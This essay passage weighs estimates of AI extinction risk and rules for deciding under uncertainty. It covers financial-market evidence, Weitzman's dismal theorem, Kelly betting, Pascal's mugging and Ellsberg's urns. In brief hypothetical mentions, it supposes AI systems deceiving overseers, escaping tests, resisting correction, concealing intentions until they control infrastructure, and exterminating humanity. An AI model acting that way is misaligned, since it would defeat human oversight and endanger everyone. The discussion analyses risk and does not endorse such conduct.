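She also thinks that attention to such forecasts can increase the danger, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. If that is right, it is a reason to publicise estimates carefully, but it has no bearing on whether they are accurate.

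### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023, Cowen asked for a refereed paper with a formal model, looking for something more solid than opinion. He said in a podcast interview that year that people can examine models of COVID and climate change, argue about the assumptions and test them against data, but that two decades of serious discussion about AI had not produced a single model.

People have made attempts both before and since. One listener built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By his account, he sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems fair, because the collapse follows from the assumption that deception will overtake oversight, which is the point in dispute.

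*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in an essay competition, treats catastrophe as the last in a series of conditional steps, and allows for people's estimates of the probabilities of these steps differing by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. He thinks averages are misleading when the inputs are this uncertain, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

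That phrasing can also mislead. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a theory on which the risk is 1%, and 40% confident in one on which it is 50%. She can truthfully say that the risk is probably below 3%. But her credence in catastrophe should be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50%, or 20.6%, and she needs that figure to decide what to do.

A published model would therefore be useful mainly for showing critics which assumption to attack. It could be more useful if it also made checkable predictions. Ord and colleagues recommend asking how many smaller, more common disasters an estimate implies, and comparing that with the number that have occurred. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone presumably expects many lesser incidents first, such as systems breaking out of tests or resisting correction, and can say how many. If almost none occur, her theory loses support well before 2100, unless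 it implies that AI systems will behave well until the end.

### Why worriers don't bet against the market

As a second test, Cowen asks why people who fear catastrophe don't insure themselves by buying put options (*Mistakes in financial economics*, Marginal Revolution, August 2026). A put is the right to sell a share, or an index of shares, at a fixed price before a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put costs little and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping one's other savings in shares. He sees few worried people doing this, and takes it as a sign that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly.

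Cowen was answering Tom Chivers, a science writer who thinks that AI will most likely give the economy an enormous boost but has a real chance of killing everyone. Chivers says that betting on a market fall would be a terrible idea if AI boosts the economy and pointless if it kills everyone. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when put options would pay off and their owners could still spend the money.

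The dispute depends on how often an AI catastrophe would begin with a market crash. Suppose a put option pays 50 times its price in a crash, and the market prices it as if the chance of a crash were 2% a year. An investor who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and expects every such catastrophe to begin with a crash, should estimate the total chance of a crash at about 3%. The option is then worth one and a half times its price to her, and Cowen is right that she should buy it. If she expects only one AI catastrophe in ten to begin with a crash, the total chance is 2.1% and the option is worth just 5% more than its price, a gain that the seller's margin could easily wipe out.

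Some worriers do expect share prices to keep rising until the catastrophe. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project, AI exterminates humanity. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the Dow Jones share index has by then passed one million, about twenty times its level in late 2026. Anyone in that scenario who had bought puts every year would have lost all the money they spent on them.

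Cowen takes up the objection in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). One critic had told him that AI systems would already control all the infrastructure by the time people started to worry. Cowen answers that the critic is already worried, and asks why nobody else would start to worry as evidence accumulates. He says that anyone who expects this is treating themselves as an oracle. He grants that the position isn't strictly contradictory. Someone could think on general grounds that a capable AI would hide its intentions, and conclude that traders will see no new evidence until it is too late. But she then gives up one way of being proved right, and should expect other people to ask for some other kind of evidence.

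Yglesias knows prominent worriers who recommend the opposite bet, buying call options that pay off only if the stock market rises very fast. Cowen dismisses long positions as easy bets because shares give a normal return even if the investor's reasons for buying them are wrong. But these options expire worthless if shares rise at their usual pace. An optimist might buy them too, though, and Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

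Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, replies to Cowen that a pessimist who adds up the future profits of American companies can arrive at about twenty times next year's earnings, which is roughly what their shares cost now. In a simplified case where profits grow as fast as investors discount them, each future year's profits are worth as much today as this year's, so twenty years of profits are worth twenty times this year's. Someone certain that the world will end in twenty years could therefore still think today's share prices fair.

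Even if everyone worried about the risk failed Cowen's test, that would be evidence about their sincerity or their skill at finance, not about the size of the risk. The low price of puts is better evidence about the risk because traders lose money when they are wrong, but a radical agnostic like Cowen should doubt that traders can predict that far ahead.

### Real interest rates

Real interest rates, the rates that remain after inflation, would rise if enough people expected either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe. Share prices are harder to interpret because a boom would raise them and a catastrophe would lower them. Someone who expects to be rich or dead in ten years has less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Economists who made this argument around the end of 2022 pointed out that real rates were low. The United States was paying about 1.6%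 on ten-year debt, and in 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year bond at −2.4%. The economists inferred that investors didn't think either outcome was very likely for at least thirty to fifty years.

How much the danger raises interest rates depends on how large and how near people think it is. A 90% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 21% a year, and savers who believed in it would want roughly that much extra interest. Rates that high would be obvious, so it is safe to say that investors don't believe this. Hubinger's 10% would add only about one percentage point, which would be hard to detect because the American ten-year rate had risen by more than two and a half points for ordinary reasons in the months before the economists wrote. A 33% risk spread over a century would add about 0.4 points.

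Interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't share the views of the most extreme pessimists, but only weak evidence that they don't share Alexander's. They count just as much against a belief that AI will soon make everyone rich. Shapira seems to find the evidence from interest rates harder to answer than the question about puts, since he titled that part of his discussion "Where Cowen Has Me".

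### Pinker's forecasts and Alexander's

Steven Pinker distrusts the estimates for a different reason, which Cowen quoted with general approval in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Pinker said that people who worry about AI build a long chain of abstract reasoning on a few assumptions, adding more dubious assumptions as they go. He is right that this makes their conclusion less reliable, but he still has to argue separately that the risk is low.

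In the autumn of 2026, Pinker and Alexander argued publicly, partly over how to read a forecast. In his November essay, Pinker writes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, which makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Alexander never gave that range, which combines separate estimates he made in 2023 and 2026. The comparison with Rubio still shows how different the two kinds of probability are, because traders with money at stake set the odds on the nomination, and the winner will be known in 2028.

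Pinker also notes that the most likely year in *AI 2027* was then about six weeks away. But the extermination he quotes from it takes place in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% over the following decades, an uneventful 2027 eliminates only a fifth of the probability she assigned.

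Alexander reviews Pinker's record on AI. In 2022, when language models were failing at sums like adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. Later models handled the sums easily. In 2023, he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

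Those mistakes are a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's opinion about what the next models will be able to do. But being wrong about arithmetic is not much evidence against his other argument, that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, because that argument is about what AI systems will want.

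## When unequal stakes turn uncertainty into a reason for caution

When nobody knows how large a risk is, people who favour caution sometimes argue that the uncertainty is itself a reason to be careful. Climate scientists have developed this argument furthest. Owen Paterson, a former British environment minister, called on the UK to scrap its climate targets, citing "considerable uncertainty" about the effects of carbon emissions. Pancost and Lewandowsky, in *Climate 'uncertainty' is no excuse for climate inaction*, answered that greater uncertainty calls for more caution, because it makes continuing to emit a bigger gamble.

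The slogan is true of some dangers but not others, depending mostly on how the harm changes with whatever people are uncertain about.

### Damage that rises faster than its cause

Suppose the damage from global warming equals the square of the warming in degrees. If the world is certain to warm by 3 °C, the damage is 9 units. If there is an even chance of 1 °C or 5 °C, the average warming is still 3 °C, but the damage will be either 1 or 25, so the expected damage is 13. Compared with 3 °C of warming, the bad case adds 16 units of damage, while the good case saves only 8.

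This curve is convex, meaning it gets steeper as it rises. When the damage curve is convex, spreading the possibilities out around the same average always raises the expected damage, a result known as Jensen's inequality. When damage is the square of warming, the increase equals the variance, the standard measure of spread. Here that is 4, the difference between 9 and 13.

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, applied this to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. They simulated several distributions with the same average, 3 °C, but different amounts of spread. Raising the standard deviation from about 0.5 °C to about 2.5 °C increased the average damage from 9.27 to 14.83 and the chance of more than 5 °C of warming from 0.06% to 14.5%.

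They used the square only as an illustration, and a realistic curve can give a much smaller effect. Under one formula that the economist William Nordhaus has favoured, warming of 3 °C causes damage of about 1.8% of world output. With an even chance of 1 °C or 5 °C, the expected damage is about 3.2%. The difference is a reason to do more about emissions than if 3 °C were certain, but hardly a reason to do everything possible.

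Sea walls give a similar result without any assumption about economic damage. If engineers are certain the sea will rise by half a metre, they can keep the risk of flooding constant by raising a wall by half a metre. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that with a realistic amount of uncertainty about the rise, the engineers would need to raise it by about a metre. Each extra centimetre of sea level multiplies the frequency of floods, so a rise 10 centimetres above the expected level would add more floods than a rise 10 centimetres below it would prevent.

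Economists often discount future damage, but Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that this does not cancel the effect. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, they say, the damage also comes sooner, so discounting reduces it less.

However, the argument assumes that the average stays the same. It also assumes that the damage keeps accelerating, and some harms don't. Suppose a town has a 4-metre wall beside a river. If the river is certain to rise by 3 metres, the town is safe, but if it is equally likely to rise by 1 metre or 5 metres, the town has a 50% chance of flooding. If the wall is only 2 metres high, a certain rise of 3 metres will flood the town, while the same uncertainty gives it a 50% chance of staying dry.

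The climate simulations contain both cases. As the spread grew, the chance of passing 5 °C went up, but the chance of passing 2 °C fell from about 99% to under 58%. Lewandowsky and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because warming does more and more damage beyond 2 °C. They are right about warming, but extinction is more like the flooded town if all that matters is whether people survive. Uncertainty about AI should therefore worry someone who expects it to stay well short of a fatal level, but reassure someone who expects it to go far beyond one.

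Simulations in Part II of *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* show that greater uncertainty makes efforts to cut emissions more likely to miss a target such as 2 °C. This is another result about a threshold, so it should reverse for a plan so weak that everyone expects it to miss the target by a wide margin.

Cowen could also use Jensen's inequality, because benefits can be convex too, so convexity alone does not favour caution. An economy that grows by 2% a year will be about 7 times as large after a century. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3% a year, the economy's expected size is about 11 times today's, because growth compounds. Uncertainty about how much AI will speed up growth therefore raises the expected size of the economy. This advantage shrinks, and may disappear, if people gain less from extra wealth as they get richer.

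### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a far stronger conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He found that, under fairly general conditions, there is no upper limit to how much people should be willing to give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. He called this the dismal theorem.

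The argument depends on how fast harm grows compared with how fast probability falls as disasters become more severe. With a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, the probability falls so fast that very severe disasters contribute almost nothing to the expected harm. With a fat-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly. The table compares the two in an invented example where harm doubles with each step of severity. A disaster of severity s has a probability of 1/4^s under the thin tail and 1/s^4 under the fat tail.

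| Severity | Harm | Harm × probability, thin tail | Harm × probability, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.000001 | 6.6 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | practically 0 | about 430,000 |

An analyst can ignore everything beyond severity 20 in the thin-tailed case with almost no effect on the expected harm. In the fat-tailed case, the expected harm is infinite because each further step in severity eventually adds more than the one before.

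Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from a limited number of studies or observations, so they must allow for it being wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount gets rid of it, because disasters are rare and provide few observations. He concludes that, other things being equal, vague probabilities of extreme disasters are harder to ignore than precise ones, which is the strongest form of the claim that uncertainty is a reason for caution.

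To show that climate change might be such a case, he estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases had about a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10 °C, and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20 °C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude".

Weitzman didn't think that people should literally pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he assumed that consumption could not fall below a minimum, which he based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. Using a figure from studies of how people value their own lives, he got a minimum of about 1% of present consumption. If survival is worth ten times as much, the minimum is about 0.1%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

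### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) granted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but concluded that Weitzman's conditions don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. He gave several reasons in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Weitzman's theorem treats consumption approaching zero as infinitely bad. Suppose that people could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^−20, or even 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks that societies do, and should, tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

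He also thinks that evidence can rule out the most extreme outcomes in the tail. He derived an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12 °C from 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels recorded in an Antarctic ice core. Weitzman had anticipated this sort of reply, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme temperatures would do, so the harm remains unbounded for practical purposes.

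Nordhaus then looked at how badly economies had collapsed, using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person had fallen by more than half in about 1% of the periods he examined, so severe collapses were not very rare. But their probability fell quickly enough with severity that the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because a collapsing country can usually get food and loans from its neighbours, which would not be possible if the whole world were collapsing.

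His most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. If the worst asteroids are too large to deflect, they may account for most of the expected harm and still make no difference to what people should do. A policy should be judged by how much harm it would prevent. An argument for slowing AI therefore has to show that slowing it would make the worst outcomes less likely, however fat the tail.

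Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case of the theorem's extreme result, but he wanted economists to stay alert for one. The candidates he mentioned included "robotic enslavement". Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Even without the extreme result, both economists could accept that an analyst shouldn't drop the worst cases merely because their probabilities are hard to estimate. For AI, this means including extinction in the calculation, which makes the result infinite only if extinction is infinitely bad.

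### A single catastrophe

AI killing everyone is an all-or-nothing event, so the spread makes no difference to how likely it is.

A danger with an even chance of being 1% or 19% likely is more uncertain than one that everyone knows to be 10% likely, but it isn't more dangerous. If 1,000 worlds faced the known 10% risk, 100 would be destroyed. If 1,000 worlds faced the uncertain danger, 500 would have a 1% risk and 5 of those would be destroyed, while the other 500 would have a 19% risk and 95 of those would be destroyed, which is also 100 in total.

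Lewandowsky and colleagues consider experts who disagree about the chance that warming will pass some threshold, but whose estimates average 20%. The chance remains 20% however much the experts disagree, so someone who cares only about the threshold has no more reason to worry when they disagree more. Lewandowsky and colleagues treat greater disagreement as a reason for concern because it makes a very high risk likelier, but if the average is still 20%, some experts must also be giving very low estimates.

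Uncertainty still matters if admitting it changes the average estimate of the risk. Someone who allows that her own argument may be mistaken should raise a very low estimate and be more cautious, but lower a very high one and be less cautious.

The spread of estimates also matters if somebody can find out which estimate is right before the decision, or if people choose by a rule that doesn't rely on averages. Someone who has to decide now and weighs outcomes only by their average probability can ignore the spread.

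### The same danger every year

Many dangers last for years, and uncertainty about the yearly risk makes surviving them more likely. Suppose one civilization is known to face a 1% risk of extinction every year. Another has an even chance of facing no risk or a constant 2% risk each year. The average risk in the first year is the same for both.

| Years | Chance of surviving a certain 1% a year | Chance of surviving if the risk is 0% or 2% a year |
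|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% |

This happens because a civilization can be destroyed only once. Over a century, raising the yearly risk from zero to 1% lowers the chance of survival by 63 percentage points, from 100% to 37%. Raising it from 1% to 2% lowers the chance by only 23 more points, since most civilizations facing 1% would have died anyway. The good half of the gamble therefore raises the chance of survival by more than the bad half lowers it. Jensen's inequality applies here too, but the convex curve now shows survival instead of damage.

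Uncertainty about the danger of a continuing activity can make it look better than one with a known risk and the same average. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let laboratories handle a new class of virus indefinitely. If the work carries a known 1% risk of extinction every year, it is very likely to end in disaster. If the average annual risk is the same but there is at least an even chance that the work is perfectly safe, there is at least an even chance that it never ends in disaster. This doesn't make either case acceptable, but following the slogan that uncertainty calls for caution would mean ranking them the wrong way round.

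The same mathematics leads to a different conclusion about risks that people run only once. Suppose humanity must decide whether to take a gamble this year that could end everything, and will face some background risk every year afterwards. If the background risk is known to be 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 100 years, so that is what it stands to lose. If the background risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99% a year, the average is still 1%, but the expected future is about 5,000 years, because at the lower risk humanity can expect to last 10,000. For anyone who cares about future generations, uncertainty about later dangers makes it more important to get through the present one.

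### Staking everything

Alexander made his own argument about irreversible bets in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a 2023 essay published a few weeks before his dispute with Cowen. The title refers to a rule for gamblers that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, devised in 1956.

Suppose a gambler with £100 can bet as often as she likes on a coin that comes up in her favour 60% of the time. If she wins, she doubles her stake, and if she loses, the stake is gone. Staking everything every time gives the highest expected value. After one round she has a 60% chance of £200, which averages £120, and after ten rounds the average is about £619. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance (0.6^10) that she wins all ten rounds and has £102,400. If she loses even once, she has nothing left and can't bet again.

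For an even-money bet, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction of one's money equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here that is 60% − 40%, so she stakes 20% of whatever she has each round. If she wins the expected six rounds out of ten, she ends with about £122. This is much less than £619, but she will probably get an amount close to £122, and she never loses everything. *Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong*, a post about betting strategies, compares this with a more timid gambler who stakes only 8%. After a hundred rounds, the Kelly gambler has about an 18% chance of having less than she started with. The timid gambler's chance is about 6%, but she typically wins less.

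Alexander thinks technology is a great bet, but that nobody should stake everything on a bet, even a great one. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, the failures do limited harm and the successes more than make up for them. If each failure would instead destroy the world, people have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. He therefore treats AI differently from the many technologies he thinks people have regulated too heavily.

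The analogy has limits. Kelly's rule is right for someone who wants her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run or, equivalently, who values each doubling of her money the same. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* points out that this growth rate can be a poor guide to what a person wants. A woman who needs £200 by tonight for an operation should stake her £100 on the coin. Someone who gives every pound to a charity that can always use another may also have reason to bet more than Kelly's rule recommends.

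Applied strictly, the rule is also too cautious. Someone who values each doubling equally has to treat losing everything as infinitely bad, so she will never bet all she has, even with a 99.9999% chance of winning. Nordhaus's asteroid example raised the same problem. Alexander is less strict. He accepts that every technology carries some minute risk of destroying the world, and mentions the first vaccinations, which people were right to try. His argument is strong if the chance of disaster is 50% but weak if it is one in a hundred billion, so how far it applies to AI depends on the size of the risk.

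Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, objects more broadly to averaging over outcomes that include ruin. If a hundred people each play Russian roulette once for a large prize, about 83 of them survive and get rich. Someone who plays a hundred times has about a one in 80 million chance of surviving, so the average result for the hundred people is a very poor guide to her own prospects. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and several colleagues apply this to whole societies. If a society repeats a policy with a small chance of ruin often enough, ruin is almost certain. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis isn't suitable for such risks.

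That conclusion depends on the risk recurring without shrinking. If a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin arises every year for ever, ruin is practically certain. But if the risk is 1% this century and halves every century after that, the total can never exceed 2%. A rule against every chance of ruin would also forbid every option, because asteroids and pandemics could cause ruin with or without AI. People would therefore still have to compare probabilities.

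An expected-value calculation can account for ruin if it includes everything that would be lost. A gambler who goes broke loses her last stake and the profit from every favourable bet she could have made afterwards. Human extinction would likewise end all later chances to correct mistakes and do better. Anyone who values extinction merely as the worst of many bad years has underestimated the loss, and should be more cautious than her calculation suggests.

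### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are large enough, even a minute probability can seem to justify almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom told a well-known version of it in a 2009 article of that name. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how unlikely he thinks it is and raises the offer until it more than makes up for the odds. If Pascal thinks the chance is one in a trillion, a promise of ten trillion happy days is worth ten happy days on average, which is surely more than his wallet is worth. Pascal can't find the mistake in this reasoning, so he hands over the wallet.

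One reply is that the promise should become less believable as it grows. Someone who offers a billion times as much may be more than a billion times less likely to deliver. That may justify refusing the mugger, but it doesn't show that every large prize is unlikely enough to offset its size.

The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He thinks each person may choose their own threshold, and sets his at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, on the grounds that such men don't worry about it.

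The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). "Fanaticism" here means accepting that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certainty of a merely good one. Suppose someone can save one life for sure. A 90% chance of saving a million seems better. Cutting that chance by a tenth, to 81%, seems better still if the number saved becomes vastly larger. After 200 such steps, the chance is less than one in a billion, yet each step seemed like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say that at some step a slightly lower chance outweighs any increase in lives saved, or else deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall. Wilkinson thinks these alternatives are worse than fanaticism.

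The dispute is far from settled, but it doesn't cover a credence near 1%, which is a hundred times Buffon's limit and about twenty trillion times Monton's. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI is also above both. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 1%, and this isn't usually considered fanatical. A 1% risk can also deserve attention without an enormous payoff. A 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War.

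A critic can still say that 1% is the wrong number, but that objection concerns the evidence for the estimate and doesn't require a theory of tiny probabilities.

The harder cases concern what any one person can do about the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He doesn't claim to know that they can, and he says he is very unsure how worried to be.

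The sum is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If mathematicians could instead remove only a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk were 1%, the expected number of lives saved would be 82,000. Either result would be well worth the work of a few thousand people, as long as the work didn't also speed up dangerous research. But the assumption that mathematicians can make this much difference is doubtful, and supporting it would require some account of what they would prove and how developers would use it.

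Suppose they can, and that 10,000 of them share the work equally. Each then lowers the risk by one in ten million, which is worth about 820 lives. A mathematician who followed Buffon would ignore a chance that small and go back to her own research. If all 10,000 reasoned like this, they would give up a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone, which even Buffon would take seriously. So whether a limit on small probabilities rules out the work depends on whether people apply it to one person's contribution or to the whole project. Monton's limit is low enough to avoid the problem here.

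Gowers's calculation isn't a Pascal's mugging, because it counts only people who are alive now. If the mathematicians' effect were one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, they could expect to save less than a hundredth of a life, and nobody would tell them to change careers. Tiny probabilities can dominate the calculation only when the stakes can grow without limit, as they can when future generations count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves the equivalent of a hundred million lives.

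With numbers that large, an opponent can make a similar argument for going ahead. There may be a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will need advanced AI to stop some later catastrophe and that a delay of a few years will make it arrive too late. Multiplied by 10^16 lives, that chance comes to an expected ten million lives. People can at least use evidence to argue about a 1% chance, but nobody can say with any confidence whether a chance this small is larger or smaller than the corresponding one in the argument for caution.

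## Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

An expected value calculation needs a probability for every outcome, and nobody has evidence for figures like one in a billion. Decision theorists have devised other rules for people who lack reliable probabilities. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range instead of a single number. These rules conflict even over a very simple choice.

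Suppose a government must decide what to do about a new technology that will prove either safe or catastrophic. It can go ahead now, delay for a few years of testing, or forgo the technology. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Option | If the technology is safe | If it is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay and test | 80 | −60 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 |

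Delaying gives up a fifth of the benefit if the technology is safe, but if it is catastrophic, testing exposes most of the danger and reduces the harm from 1,000 to 60.

If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is 100 − 1,100p and that of delaying is 80 − 140p. Going ahead is best if p is below about 2.1%, delaying if p is between that and about 57%, and forgoing if p is higher. A minister who can say only that p is between 1% and 20% cannot choose this way, because going ahead is best at the bottom of her range and delaying is best at the top.

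### Rules that use no probabilities

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −60 and 0, so by this rule the minister should forgo the technology. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions on this rule in the 1940s, borrowing from game theory. Expecting the worst makes sense against an opponent who wins whatever you lose, but less sense when the outcome depends on nature, which isn't trying to win.

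The rule's best-known defect is that it ignores everything except the worst outcome. Suppose that, compared with delaying, going ahead would gain a million units in the safe case and lose a single unit in the catastrophic one. A minister who followed maximin would still forgo the technology.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by their regret, which is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same situation. If the technology is safe, the best payoff is 100 and forgoing it has a payoff of 0, so forgoing it has a regret of 100. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

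| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay and test | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Forgo | 100 | 0 | 100 |

By this rule the minister should delay. Minimax regret treats the case for going ahead more fairly than maximin does, because it counts missed benefits as well as harm. Its defect is that the answer can depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose an adviser suggests forgoing the technology but paying for a large study of its hazards, which would lead to valuable discoveries only if the hazards are real. This option is worth −50 if the technology is safe and 50 if it is catastrophic. The largest regrets are now 1,050 for going ahead, 110 for delaying, 100 for forgoing and 150 for the study. Adding the study means the minister should switch from delaying to forgoing, even though she should reject the study itself.

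Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism, also in 1951. Each option gets the score

a × (best payoff) + (1 − a) × (worst payoff)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how optimistic the person is. The minister should forgo the technology if her a is below about 0.43, delay if it is between 0.43 and about 0.98, and go ahead only if it is higher still.

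These equal 1 minus the thresholds from the expected value calculation. In this table, no option does worse in the safe case than in the catastrophic one, so the weight on the best case affects the choice in the same way as a probability that the technology is safe. A minister who refuses to give a probability but puts a weight of 0.9 on the best case will choose as if she thought catastrophe 10% likely.

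Hurwicz's rule has a defect when there are more than two possible situations. Unlike expected value, it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose policies A and B each have a hundred possible outcomes. Under A, the worst is −10, the best is 100 and the other 98 are all 99. Under B, the worst is −10, the best is 101 and the other 98 are all −9. Anyone who follows Hurwicz's rule and gives any weight to the best case must choose B.

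### Ellsberg's urns

Many sensible people don't treat unknown odds like known ones, even when they think carefully. This is a reason to doubt that these defects show people should always settle on a probability and use expected value. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) gives the classic demonstration, which uses two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains 50 of each. A player wins $100 if she draws the colour she has bet on.

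Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather draw from Urn II whether the bet is on red or black. No probabilities fit those choices. A player who avoids Urn I for red because she thinks red is less than 50% likely there must think black is more than 50% likely, so she should prefer Urn I for black.

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Ellsberg had only questioned people about it informally, but in their survey of later research, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call it ubiquitous in the real world.

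Another of his urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ambiguity-averse people prefer A to B and D to C, because they know the odds of A and D. This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the size of a payoff that two options share in some event shouldn't affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100. Otherwise, C pays the same as A and D pays the same as B, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance".

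People who think ambiguity aversion is irrational have a good argument about Urn I. A player who may choose her colour can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. If the urn holds 30 red balls, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70%, or 50%, and any other mix gives the same result. Since she can always turn Urn I into an even bet, she has no reason to pay extra for Urn II. Ellsberg reports that Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, had run experiments in which students could use this trick, and that Raiffa thought people who break Savage's rules may just need more practice in following them.

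Ellsberg avoided the coin trick by fixing the colour whenever he asked people to choose between the urns. Most real decisions also fix the bet, because a government that faces a dangerous technology can't choose to bet on the danger instead. Ellsberg also thought it mattered that people kept to their choices on reflection, and that their behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" enough to follow a rule of its own. Savage's defenders can still reply that a player whose colour is fixed has no reason to think it the rarer one, unless she suspects that somebody filled the urn to cheat her. Neither side has a decisive argument, and whether someone sees the urn choices as a persistent error or as a counterexample to Savage's sure-thing principle will depend on how confident they already are in the principle.

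Even if ambiguity aversion is rational, it supports whichever option has the better-known odds, which isn't always the cautious one. Forgoing the technology looks like Urn II in the minister's table only because the table lists its value as 0 whatever happens.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gives a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices. A person starts with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, calculates each option's expected value for every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

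Across the minister's range of 1% to 20%, none of the three options does worse than it does at 20%, where going ahead is worth −120, delaying is worth 52 and forgoing is worth 0. Under this rule, she should therefore delay. The rule also explains the choice of A over B and of D over C in the bets on the 90-ball urn. The lowest expected value is $33 for A and $0 for B, and $67 for D and $33 for C.

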